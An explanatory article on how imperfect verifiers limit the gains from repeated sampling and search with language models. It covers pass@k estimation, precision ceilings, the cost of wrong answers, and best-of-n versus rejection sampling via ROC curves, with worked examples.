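# Imperfect verifiers as a limit on repeated sampling and search

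## What are repeated sampling, search and verification?

Repeated sampling means asking a language model the same question many times and keeping one of the answers, to get a better result than a single attempt would give. It works because a model normally chooses each next word partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt vary in quality. Search applies the same idea earlier, by comparing unfinished answers and devoting computation to the promising ones. Both methods rely on verification to choose among the candidates. Researchers group these methods under "test-time scaling" or "inference scaling", meaning the use of extra computation when a model answers rather than during its training.

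Suppose a programmer asks for a short function and the model writes 100 candidate programs. The system runs each one against a set of unit tests (small checks that run a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one) and returns a program that passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tried this with Codex-S, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written Python problems with about eight tests each. A single program per problem passed the tests 37.7% of the time. With 100 programs per problem, at least one passed on 77.5% of the problems. When the system chose without the tests, by submitting the program to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability, its choice passed on 44.5% of the problems. Most of the benefit of the extra programs therefore depended on having a good way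 to choose among them.

The 77.5% may be too high because the same tests both chose and graded the programs. A program with a bug that no test catches counts as solved.

The generator is the model that writes the candidates, and the verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores them. Ground truth is whether a candidate is actually correct, regardless of the verifier's output. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. Verified success is the probability that the one answer submitted is correct. It cannot exceed coverage, and the two are equal only if the verifier selects a correct candidate whenever there is one, which is why Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as selection by an oracle.

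### Estimating coverage

If each candidate for a task is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the coverage of N candidates is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.05, ten candidates give 40% coverage and a hundred give 99.4%. The formula applies to a single task, and using an average p across tasks can greatly overestimate coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of a small Llama model that solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. With that average, the formula gives 96% coverage for ten tries. The measured solve rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

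Nobody knows p in advance, so experimenters estimate coverage from a finite batch. They draw n candidates for a task, count the c that are correct, and for any k up to n compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k candidates that contain no correct one. With n = 10 candidates, c = 2 correct and k = 3, there are C(8, 3) = 56 groups without a correct candidate out of C(10, 3) = 120, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 49%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut underestimates coverage systematically. It amounts to drawing from the batch with replacement, so the same failed candidate can turn up twice.

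Their own estimator does not have this bias. Any k of the n candidates are independent draws, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction of groups of k in which every candidate fails therefore has expected value (1 − p)^k as well. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. In programming benchmarks, "correct" usually means "passes the tests", so a published pass@k reflects true coverage only to the extent that the tests accurately identify correct programs.

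### Two error rates, and precision

A verifier that accepts or rejects candidates can err by rejecting a correct one (a false negative) or accepting a wrong one (a false positive). Its true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Its precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

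Take 1,000 candidates of which 100 are correct, and a verifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Rejected | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepts 90 of the 900 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 10%. Those 90 make up half of the 180 answers it accepts. A user told that the verifier "wrongly accepts one in ten" could misread this as meaning that nine in ten accepted answers are correct.

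The gap comes from the share of the generator's candidates that are correct. *Odds Law* (2026) states that acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by the verifier's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, provided those rates do not change with the generator. Here the ratio is 9, so odds of 1 to 9 before checking become 1 to 1 afterwards. On an easier task, where half the candidates are correct, the same verifier yields odds of 9 to 1, a precision of 90%. On a harder one, where one candidate in a hundred is correct, it yields odds of 1 to 11, and about 92% of what it accepts is wrong. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical treatment of automated discovery, also finds that at a fixed false positive rate, invalid results eventually make up most of those accepted as genuine new results become rarer.

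The literature does not always distinguish the share of wrong answers that pass the verifier from the share of passing answers that are wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) plot a "false positive rate" that rises with the number of attempts, which seems to be the second quantity. They also report that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar reports that verifier false positive rates rise with the generator's capability. Both can be true. For example, a strong model might be right 90% of the time and make mistakes subtle enough that tests accept 30% of them, while a weak model is right 30% of the time and tests accept only 10% of its mistakes. If the tests accept every correct program, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 19% of the weak model's.

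False negatives mainly increase the number of draws a system needs. If a verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, one candidate in ten is correct, and the true positive rate is 90%, the system needs about 11 draws on average. Halving the true positive rate raises this to about 22, but the submitted answer is still correct. Stroebl and colleagues argue on these grounds that false negatives are the lesser problem. They acknowledge that a verifier might reject every correct solution to some task, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. More draws cannot correct a false positive, because the system submits the wrong answer and stops sampling.

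False negatives are no longer harmless once a verifier also accepts wrong candidates. In the table, halving the true positive rate leaves 45 correct candidates among 135 accepted, so precision drops from a half to a third.

### Ways of choosing

Rejection sampling draws candidates until the verifier accepts one, or until a score passes a threshold, and submits that candidate. In the table the verifier accepts 180 candidates in 1,000, so finding one it accepts takes between five and six draws on average. The designer must decide whether the system abstains or submits an unverified answer if the budget runs out first. A common variant draws a fixed batch, discards the candidates that fail, and ranks the rest by another signal, such as the model's own probability for each. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this variant verifier-constrained selection.

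Best-of-n draws n candidates and submits the one with the highest verifier score. Only the order of the scores matters, so it needs no threshold. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives an estimator for its accuracy, modelled on pass@k. The estimator sorts N scored candidates from best to worst. A candidate with i others above it has the highest score in C(N−i−1, k−1) of the C(N, k) possible groups of k, so best-of-k accuracy is the sum of these counts over the correct candidates, divided by C(N, k). Suppose four candidates, in order of score, are wrong, right, right and wrong. They rank first in 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the six possible pairs, so a correct candidate ranks first in three pairs and best-of-2 accuracy is 50%. The pass@2 of the same batch is 83%. Picking a candidate at random would also give 50%, so this scorer captures none of the available gain.

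Majority vote submits the most frequent final answer. Hariri and colleagues prefer the term "plurality vote", since the winner may have fewer than half the votes. The method needs no separate verifier, but a program must be able to tell whether two answers match, so it suits numerical answers but not essays. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that it also cannot find a rare correct answer, because a solution that appears a few times in 10,000 samples does not change which answer is most common. A variant weights each vote by its verifier score.

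Tree search applies the verifier before the answers are complete. The generator extends a partial solution in several directions, the verifier scores the results, and the system drops the weak ones. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. Monte Carlo tree search completes or evaluates partial solutions and uses the results to decide which branches to explore further. Pruning saves computation, but it makes false negatives much more harmful than in rejection sampling. Hariri and colleagues note that if the search discards every partial solution that leads to a correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer. Pruning is safe only when a failed check guarantees that no continuation could be correct, which learned scores generally cannot do.

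### Kinds of verifier

Unit tests tend to produce false positives because they run a program on a finite number of inputs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) states that any check at sampled points can refute a candidate by finding a counterexample but cannot certify that it is correct, since the fault may lie between the samples. Denser sampling narrows the gaps between samples but does not eliminate them. One faulty program that Stroebl and colleagues examined was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests did not expose this fault because they used only whole numbers.

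Tests also produce false negatives. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software repairs, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate solution. In CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, 35 of the 122 they could check had tests that rejected solutions listed in the dataset as correct. Some of those tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several.

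Simple rules that compare a final answer with a reference also tend to err by rejecting correct answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which a literal comparison treats as different answers.

A proof checker is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It is the standard example of a sound verifier, one with no false positives. Its errors are false negatives, such as when it runs out of time on a valid proof.

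Reward models are trained to give each candidate a score that reflects its quality. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, and a process reward model scores the individual steps. Because reward models rank candidates rather than simply accept or reject them, their typical error is to score a wrong candidate above a correct one. For best-of-n, these errors matter far more near the top of the ranking than near the bottom.

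A model judge is a language model that reads a candidate answer and gives a verdict, often with written reasons. Hariri and colleagues cite documented biases towards longer answers and, when the judge compares several answers, towards those in a particular position. Model judges also have trouble with plausible wrong answers, and adding a second judge often does not help. Iyengar finds that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, are accepted by at least six of eight model judges.

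People are the remaining kind of verifier. Their errors vary too much with expertise and time to fit a single label, but a reader who cannot follow an argument judges it mostly by its plausibility, which makes false positives more likely. Human attention is also the scarcest resource in this process, which is one reason to have software reduce a hundred candidates to one.

### Curves that level off and curves that fall

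An imperfect verifier can limit verified success in two different ways as the number of candidates grows. Both can occur with a hypothetical generator whose candidates are 30% correct, 69% plainly wrong, and 1% wrong in a way that exploits a flaw in the verifier.

In the first case, the verifier can only accept or reject, and it accepts both correct candidates and exploits. Verified success is 30% with one candidate, 94% with ten and 97% with a hundred. More candidates make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they do not change the proportion of correct candidates among those it accepts, so success levels off at the verifier's precision on that task, here 97%. Further sampling then wastes computation but does not make the answer worse.

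Suppose instead that the verifier gives scores, rating exploits slightly above correct answers, and the system submits the highest-scoring candidate. Verified success is again 30% with one candidate and rises to 88% with ten. It falls to 37% with a hundred candidates, because a batch of that size usually contains an exploit, and is close to zero with a thousand. The generator and the flaw are the same as before, but best-of-n selects more strongly for extreme scores as the number of candidates grows, which is known as overoptimisation.

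The score could equally have ranked the correct answers highest, in which case best-of-n would have risen past 97% toward 100%. Iyengar's general point is that accept-or-reject selection ends at the average precision of all the answers the verifier accepts, while best-of-n ends at the precision of the answers with the very highest scores, and that we have to measure which is larger.

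## How many samples help when the verifier only accepts or rejects?

With an accept-or-reject verifier, the generator's solve rate and the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates determine the level at which verified success flattens out and how many samples it takes to get there. There is a reason to stop early only if samples use resources worth saving or wrong answers do harm.

### Deriving the ceiling

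Suppose each draw from a generator independently solves a task with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct draw with probability t, its true positive rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false positive rate. A draw is then correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1−p). The total probability that the verifier accepts a draw is s = a + f(1−p).

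Rejection sampling submits the first accepted candidate. For this to be draw j and a correct answer, the verifier has to reject the first j−1 candidates, which has probability (1−s)^(j−1), and then the next candidate has to be correct and accepted, which has probability a. Adding these products for draws 1 to N gives verified success:

S_N = a + a(1−s) + … + a(1−s)^(N−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1−s)^N).

The factor in brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates. The other factor, a/s, is the verifier's precision on this task. As N grows, the first factor approaches 1 and the second stays fixed, so verified success rises towards a limit of a/s, called the precision ceiling. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) adds up the wrong acceptances in the same way and finds that, with unlimited draws, the system submits a wrong answer with probability f(1−p)/s.

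Iyengar proves the formula for a system that draws all N candidates first and then submits a random accepted one. The result is the same as for a system that stops at the first accepted candidate, because picking at random among the accepted candidates is equivalent to shuffling the batch and taking the first one the verifier accepts.

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, then on a task with p = 0.1, a = 0.09 and s = 0.135, so the ceiling a/s is two thirds. On a task with p = 0.01, a = 0.009 and s = 0.0585, so the ceiling is about 15%.

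| Draws | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Verified success, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Verified success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| 30 | 96% | 66% | 26% | 13% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 67% | 63% | 15% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 67% | >99.9% | 15% |

A thousand samples on the harder task almost certainly include a correct answer, but the system submits a wrong one about 85% of the time.

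A single draw succeeds with probability a and the ceiling is a/s, so resampling can multiply success by at most 1/s, which is 7.4 on the easier task and 17 on the harder one. The system also needs 1/s draws on average to get an accepted answer, so the user waits more than twice as long on the harder task for an answer that is probably wrong. As p shrinks, s falls towards f. With f = 0.05, the gain can't exceed twentyfold on any task, however many candidates the system draws.

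Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, which is 18 here. A ceiling of 90% requires final odds of 9 to 1. If t stays at 0.9, the verifier can accept at most one in 90 wrong candidates when p = 0.1, and at most one in 990 when p = 0.01.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies training models on their own mathematical solutions, also finds that accepted answers are less reliable on harder problems. Its expression for this reliability does not depend on the number of samples. If a team keeps sampling until every problem has an accepted solution, the solutions to the hardest problems will therefore be the least reliable in its training set.

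In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a verifier's precision predicts how much resampling helps. They define "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy, which is the most that unlimited rejection sampling could add. They tested every pairing of 12 models as generator and verifier, including each model with itself, and let the generator try each problem up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. Predicted and measured gains were considerably more strongly correlated at ten attempts than at three, as one would expect if the measured gains were approaching their maximum.

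### Small budgets hide the problem

When the number of samples N is small, an imperfect verifier can do almost as well as one that has the same true positive rate, tp, but never accepts a wrong candidate. The latter succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − tp)^N, and Iyengar shows that the imperfect verifier falls short of this by at most N times the average false positive rate.

In the proof, both verifiers check the same candidates. They make the same decision on every correct one, so the submitted answer can differ only if the imperfect verifier accepts at least one wrong candidate. Each draw produces such a candidate with probability f(1−p), so the probability of getting at least one in N draws is at most N·f(1−p), which is at most N·f.

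This bound is often far above the true loss. For the task with p = 0.1, ten draws give a success rate of 61% with no false positives and 51% with f = 0.05. The loss is 10 percentage points, but the bound is 50. The bound is too high because it counts every batch with a wrongly accepted candidate as a loss, although the system may still pick a correct candidate from that batch, or the batch may have contained no correct candidate. At 20 draws the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative.

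The bound is informative when N·f is small. With f = 0.001 and ten draws, the loss is at most one percentage point on any task. That loss is small enough to accept if ten draws are all anyone needs, but it also means a ten-draw experiment can reveal very little about the ceiling. If p is also 0.001 and t is 0.9, the success rate approaches 47% with unlimited sampling, compared with 100% for a perfect verifier.

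### Why the curve does not fall on one task

In rejection sampling, the system makes draw N+1 only if the verifier has rejected the first N candidates. Without that draw, the system would submit nothing, which the formula counts as a failure. The extra draw can lead only to a success or another failure, so it cannot lower verified success.

How much extra samples help depends on what the system does when the sampling budget runs out. Lu and colleagues had it submit the last attempt even if the verifier had rejected it. The success rate then starts at p, the rate for a single unchecked answer. It rises with more samples if the verifier accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones, and falls if it accepts wrong ones more often.

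Treating a wrong answer and no answer as equal failures is reasonable for a benchmark, but less reasonable for software, where a hidden bug may do more damage than a message that the system found no solution.

### What a wrong answer costs

Let a correct submission be worth 1, no submission 0, and a wrong submission −c. An accepted answer that is correct with probability q has an expected value of q − c(1−q). This is positive only if

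q > c/(1+c).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, precision must exceed 50%. If it does four times as much harm, precision must exceed 80%, and if nine times as much, 90%.

The same threshold appears in work on when language models should decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in a benchmark's instructions and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match, with 1 point deducted for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (It prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the rule gives 3.) *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes prompts with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points, for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the rule so that a correct answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, which gives answering a positive expected score when the probability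 of being correct exceeds τ. It warns that such a rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its probability of success.

That warning applies to resampling as well. If the designer knows p, t and f, the cost leads to an all-or-nothing decision. The expected payoff from up to N draws is

(q − c(1−q)) × (1 − (1−s)^N), with q = a/s.

The first factor does not depend on N, so every extra draw helps if it is positive and hurts if it is negative. For the task with p = 0.1, where q is two thirds, the payoff rises towards +0.33 at c = 1, falls towards −0.67 at c = 4, and stays at zero at c = 2 as N grows. If sampling is free and the task's difficulty is known, no intermediate N therefore beats both drawing no samples and drawing without limit.

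### Why the best number is finite when difficulty is unknown

In practice a task's difficulty is unknown, and each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 50% chance that a sample is correct, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. On both kinds, the verifier accepts 90% of correct samples and 5% of incorrect ones. It therefore accepts 47.5% of all samples on easy tasks and 5.85% on hard ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a task is easy falls from 50% to 0.525/(0.525 + 0.9415), or 36%, after one rejection and to 24% after two.

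An accepted answer is correct 95% of the time on an easy task and 15% of the time on a hard one. Hard tasks make up a growing share of those still without an accepted answer, so the precision of a first acceptance falls from 86% on the first draw to 80.4% on the second and 72% on the third. At c = 4 the threshold is 80%, so the system should make a second draw if the first is rejected, then give up if the second is rejected too.

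The average payoff per task is 0.081 with one draw, 0.083 with two and 0.048 with three. It is slightly negative with four and approaches −1.25 as the number of draws increases without limit. The second draw adds only about 0.002, and at c = 4.1 one draw would be best. At c = 1, five draws are best.

Verified success keeps rising with more draws, from 23% after one to 35% after two and 42% after three, and it approaches 55%. But the share of tasks that end in a wrong submission grows from 4% to 45% over the same range. Someone who plotted only accuracy would see it rising and have no reason to stop sampling.

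In the same example, if someone draws one candidate for every task and pools the results, 86% of the accepted candidates are correct (the pooled precision). Unlimited resampling ends at only 55%, because every hard task eventually gets an accepted answer and then counts as much as an easy one. The correct limit is the average of the ceilings on the individual tasks, which is how Iyengar computes it. Lu and colleagues use precision over a whole dataset, which can overstate the limit when difficulty varies. The correlation they report between predicted and measured gains doesn't rule out such an overstatement, because it could be perfect even if the measured gains were always half the predicted ones.

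When many tasks share one budget, rejections matter even if wrong answers carry no penalty. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) treats each unsolved problem as an option whose value can only fall as attempts fail. With a reliable verifier, it is best to spend the next attempt on the problem with the highest current probability of success. If nothing distinguishes the problems beforehand, this means trying them in turn. A method that used solve rates from a related model's past runs on the same problems, and updated its estimates after each failure, raised the share solved on the hardest workload from 14% to 27%.

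This gain persisted when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but nearly vanished when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. We would expect this from the ceiling formula. At t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, most accepted answers are wrong on any problem with a solve rate below about 5%, and hard workloads contain many such problems.

### Stroebl and colleagues' model

Stroebl and colleagues present a similar model in an appendix, using values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval's 164 Python problems. They call a task easy if Llama solves it at least half the time. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have a solve rate of 0.87, while hard tasks have a solve rate of 0.13. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Sampling carries no penalty, and submitting nothing scores zero.

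Applying the threshold to each draw separately gives its break-even penalty, the value of c at which an answer first accepted on that draw has an expected value of zero. This penalty equals the odds that such an answer is correct. The system should keep drawing as long as the next draw's break-even penalty exceeds the actual penalty for an error.

| Draw | Precision, half-and-half example | Break-even cost | Precision, Stroebl and colleagues | Break-even cost |
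|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 6.2 | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 80% | 4.1 | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 72% | 2.6 | 42% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 62% | 1.6 | 38% | 0.62 |
| Limit | 15% | 0.18 | 37% | 0.60 |

With the values Stroebl and colleagues use, the best number of draws is three at a cost of 0.7, two at 1 and one at 2. These are the three costs they plot, and the results agree with their statement that the optimum is at most three. At a cost of 10, even the first draw is not worth making. Precision drops faster than in the half-and-half example because the verifier accepts the first draw on an easy task 90% of the time, so a single rejection cuts the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%.

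The paper's equation for the expected value of each draw appears to contain a slip. It calculates the probability that sampling reaches draw k by weighting the two kinds of task by the updated beliefs, when it should use the original shares. The slip changes the height of the curves but not the best number of draws, which depends only on whether each draw's value is above or below zero. The probability is always positive, so the slip can't change that sign.

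A more important simplification is that all hard tasks share one solve rate. The break-even penalty for an error can then never fall below 0.60, and for any smaller penalty the model's optimum is to sample forever. Real hard tasks have different solve rates, and some are never solved. As sampling continues, these unsolvable tasks make up more of those that remain, and the precision of late acceptances falls towards zero. The best number of samples is then finite for any positive penalty. Stroebl and colleagues also find that the best number is low when they run real tests on generated programs, though how low depends heavily on the language model.

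### Are the draws independent and the error rates fixed?

Independence is a fair assumption when the same model answers the same prompt afresh each time. Iyengar lists duplicated answers as a form of dependence that his formula leaves out, and warns that it may bias predictions at large N. Duplicates from independent draws are harmless, however. If a particular wrong program makes up 30% of a model's wrong output on some task and passes the tests, then f is at least 0.3 on that task, and the formula already accounts for the repeats. The assumption fails when the draws influence one another, for example if the system discards duplicates or shows the model its failed attempts. Bae similarly requires separate attempts to be independent and equally likely to succeed. Each attempt may be a long chain of self-correction or a whole tree search, but the mathematics does not describe what happens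 inside it.

The assumption that error rates are fixed is harder to defend. Some wrong candidates on a task may be more convincing than others. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that this variation does not matter if the verifier checks each candidate once, because only the average acceptance rates enter the formula. It starts to matter when a system checks the same candidate repeatedly.

Even with a single check, the same average f can produce very different ceilings on verified success, depending on how f varies between tasks. On tasks with p = 0.1 and t = 0.9, an f of 0.05 everywhere gives a ceiling of 67%. If f is instead zero on nine tasks in ten and 0.5 on the tenth, the average is still 0.05 but the ceiling is about 92%, because the errors are confined to a few tasks. Iyengar finds roughly this pattern in CodeContests, where the public tests accept no wrong programs on most problems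 but a substantial share on some.

The limit also depends on whether the errors fall on easy or hard tasks. In the half-and-half example, moving all the false positives to the hard tasks (f = 0.1 there and zero on the easy ones) lowers the limit only from 55% to 54%. Moving them all to the easy tasks raises it to 95%. Iyengar reports that a language model checking software repairs is more lenient on easy issues. Estimating its error rates separately for each issue reduced the error of his forecasts from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On CodeContests, however, a version with less variation between tasks gave better forecasts, perhaps because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of each task's rates.

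Variation between tasks also changes the shape of the curve. If f is above some minimum on every task, the gap to the ceiling shrinks exponentially with N. If f is close to zero on many tasks, Iyengar can guarantee only a much slower decline, like a power of N, because success on those tasks can keep growing with coverage. A curve that is still rising slowly after several hundred samples may therefore be close to its ceiling on most tasks.

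Finally, f depends on which model wrote the candidates. On HumanEval's original tests, Iyengar measures false positive rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues find that when models act as judges, those that are better at solving problems accept wrong answers more often from themselves and their own model family, but slightly less often from other families. Anyone who switches generators therefore has to measure t and f again.

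The formula can forecast well despite these complications. Iyengar used 8 to 64 programs per CodeContests problem, allowed f to vary between problems, and predicted verified success for up to 8,192 draws with an average error of 2.1 percentage points. Extending a power-law curve fitted to the same programs gave an error of 2.8 points, so modelling the verifier helped only a little with real tests.

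## What limits selection when the verifier gives scores?

A verifier that gives scores can act as a different accept-or-reject verifier at each cutoff. In the earlier task, one candidate in ten is correct (p = 0.1) and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, for a precision ceiling of 67%. Suppose those decisions come from a score with a lenient cutoff, and that a stricter cutoff would accept 50% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones. The stricter cutoff raises the ceiling to 0.05/0.059, or 85%, but it also raises the average number of draws needed to get an accepted answer from 7.4 to 17.

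### From scores to a ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every cutoff, with the false positive rate f on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate t on the vertical axis. If the cutoff is above every score, the verifier accepts nothing, which gives the point (0, 0). Lowering the cutoff moves the point up and to the right, here through (0.01, 0.5) and (0.05, 0.9), until the verifier accepts everything at (1, 1). If the score is unrelated to correctness, the curve is the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

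The ratio t/f, which sets the precision ceiling for a given p, is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point. This slope is 50 at the strict cutoff and 18 at the lenient one. The slope of the curve itself at a point depends only on candidates with that exact score. It equals the frequency of the score among correct candidates divided by its frequency among wrong ones. If the curve is concave, getting flatter from left to right, a candidate with a higher score is at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score.

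Best-of-n has no score cutoff, but increasing the batch size has a similar effect to raising one. The highest-scoring answer in a batch of ten usually ranks in about the top tenth of everything the generator might produce, and the highest-scoring answer in a batch of a thousand in about the top thousandth. Larger batches therefore move selection towards the lower left corner of the ROC curve, where accuracy depends on how well the score separates right from wrong among the few highest-scoring answers.

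### Accuracy at equal cost

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that p and the ROC curve completely determine the accuracy of both methods on a single question. For rejection sampling, accuracy is the precision at the chosen cutoff. For best-of-n it is

1 − (1−p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(N−1) df, where ψ(f) = (1−p)(1−f) + p(1−t(f)).

The subtracted term is the probability that a wrong candidate wins. Any of the N candidates could win, and each is wrong with probability 1−p. A wrong candidate's position f among wrong candidates is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and ψ(f) is the probability that another candidate scores below it. With a perfect verifier, the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1−p)^N.

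They also prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. In the example, the lenient cutoff gives 67% accuracy for an average of 7.4 draws, while best-of-n gives 45% with seven draws and 49% with eight. At 17 draws, rejection sampling gives 85% and best-of-n gives 69%. The best-of-n figures treat candidates that score between two neighbouring cutoffs as tied.

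Rejection sampling that averages N draws accepts only the top 1/N of candidates by score, and always submits one of them. Best-of-n with a batch of N has no such candidate with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 25% for two draws and approaches 37% for large batches. Other batches contain several, so best-of-n has made more draws than it needed. Rejection sampling is also more likely to submit a candidate from any narrower slice at the top, so its submission tends to rank higher. When the curve is concave, a higher-ranked candidate is more likely to be correct.

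In exchange for this advantage, the designer controls the number of draws only indirectly, through the cutoff, and cannot easily run them in parallel. At the strict cutoff, about one run in twenty takes more than 50 draws.

### The shared limit

As the budget grows, both methods approach the same accuracy. If m is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, the limit is

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

This is the precision ceiling with m in place of t/f. In the example, m is 50 and the limit is 85%. If some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and the limit is 100%.

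Better selection among the same scores therefore cannot raise best-of-n above the level set at that corner. Dorner and colleagues suggest that the limit may also apply to training. They consider reinforcement learning that rewards a model whenever its answer's score clears a cutoff and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal trained model gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling with that cutoff. This result describes the optimum for a single question, which real training may not reach.

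### Small budgets do not reveal the limit

Gains from the first few draws depend on a different part of the ROC curve. For best-of-2, accuracy is p² + 2p(1−p)A, where A is the area under the whole curve, or equivalently the probability that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. For rejection sampling, early gains depend on the upper right corner of the curve, which shows whether the lowest-scoring candidates are nearly all wrong. A verifier can be excellent at rejecting obvious failures and still rank the highest-scoring candidates badly.

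Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is wrong but scores higher than all the rest. With 100 draws, at most 1% of batches contain such a candidate, so accuracy in the example stays close to 85%. With 10,000 draws, 63% of batches contain one and accuracy drops to about 31%. With 100,000 draws, accuracy is almost zero. If those rare candidates were correct instead, accuracy would still be close to 85% at 100 draws, but it would rise towards 100% with more draws.

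Dorner and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose best-of-n's accuracy is measured up to a given budget and its limit is below 100%. Within any chosen margin, some other scores would match those measurements but have a limit of 0%, and others would match them but have a limit of 100%. For rejection sampling, both extremes are possible even when its accuracy is known exactly up to the budget.

Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a decline, but still does not give a useful upper bound. On a concave curve made of straight segments, the error of best-of-n is a sum of terms that each shrink by a constant factor per draw. In the example it is

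15.3% + 32.1% × 0.941^N + 51.5% × 0.865^N.

The 15.3% never shrinks. If it were multiplied by 0.9999 with each draw, it would lose only 1% of its value in 100 draws but practically all of it in 100,000. It would therefore be hard to tell a permanent ceiling from slow progress towards perfect accuracy in an experiment with 100 draws.

Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, reach a related conclusion by studying how much data measurement requires. They prove that estimating a best-of-n curve up to K draws with a guaranteed margin of ±ε takes at least on the order of K/ε generated answers. For 64 draws and a margin of about three percentage points, K/ε is 2,048. With too few answers, the data could miss an answer that appears once in about 700 draws but shifts the end of the curve by more than six points. In the 185 sets of scored answers they studied, the median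 curve was within about three points of its best value by the tenth draw. Early plateaus are therefore common within measured budgets, but they don't show what happens beyond them.

### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested their results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH500, using open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. The verifier was a language model that reasoned through an answer and then rated it from 0 to 10. In most tests, they averaged five such ratings to get a finer score.

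For a few GSM8K questions, they sampled and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve and computed the accuracy it implied. On one question, with the small Qwen3-1.7B as generator, best-of-n accuracy was almost identical for all verifiers up to three draws and then diverged. On another, with Llama-3.2-3B as generator, rejection sampling beat best-of-n with equal compute for both a weak and a stronger Llama verifier, although the weak verifier's ROC curve was not fully concave. Predictions for that question were within one percentage point of the simulated results. But the simulations used the same 1,000 answers as the ROC estimates, so the close match supports the formulas but does not show that they can predict accuracy on new answers.

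For the full test sets, Qwen3-1.7B generated the answers and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored them. The researchers limited rejection sampling to 25 draws and counted a question as wrong if the verifier accepted none of them. On both datasets, rejection sampling was more accurate at small average budgets, and best-of-n caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy at small budgets but differed noticeably as the budgets grew.

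The proof covers one question at a time, so it does not cover these averages. A single cutoff for a whole dataset accepts different shares of candidates on different questions, so it also changes how the draws are spread across questions. Pooling candidates from many questions can also make a score look better than it is. Iyengar found that, for a language model scoring software repairs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 across all issues but 0.75 within a single issue. The model gives higher scores to repairs for easy issues, which raises the first figure but does not help choose between two repairs for the same issue.

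### When the highest scores are less reliable

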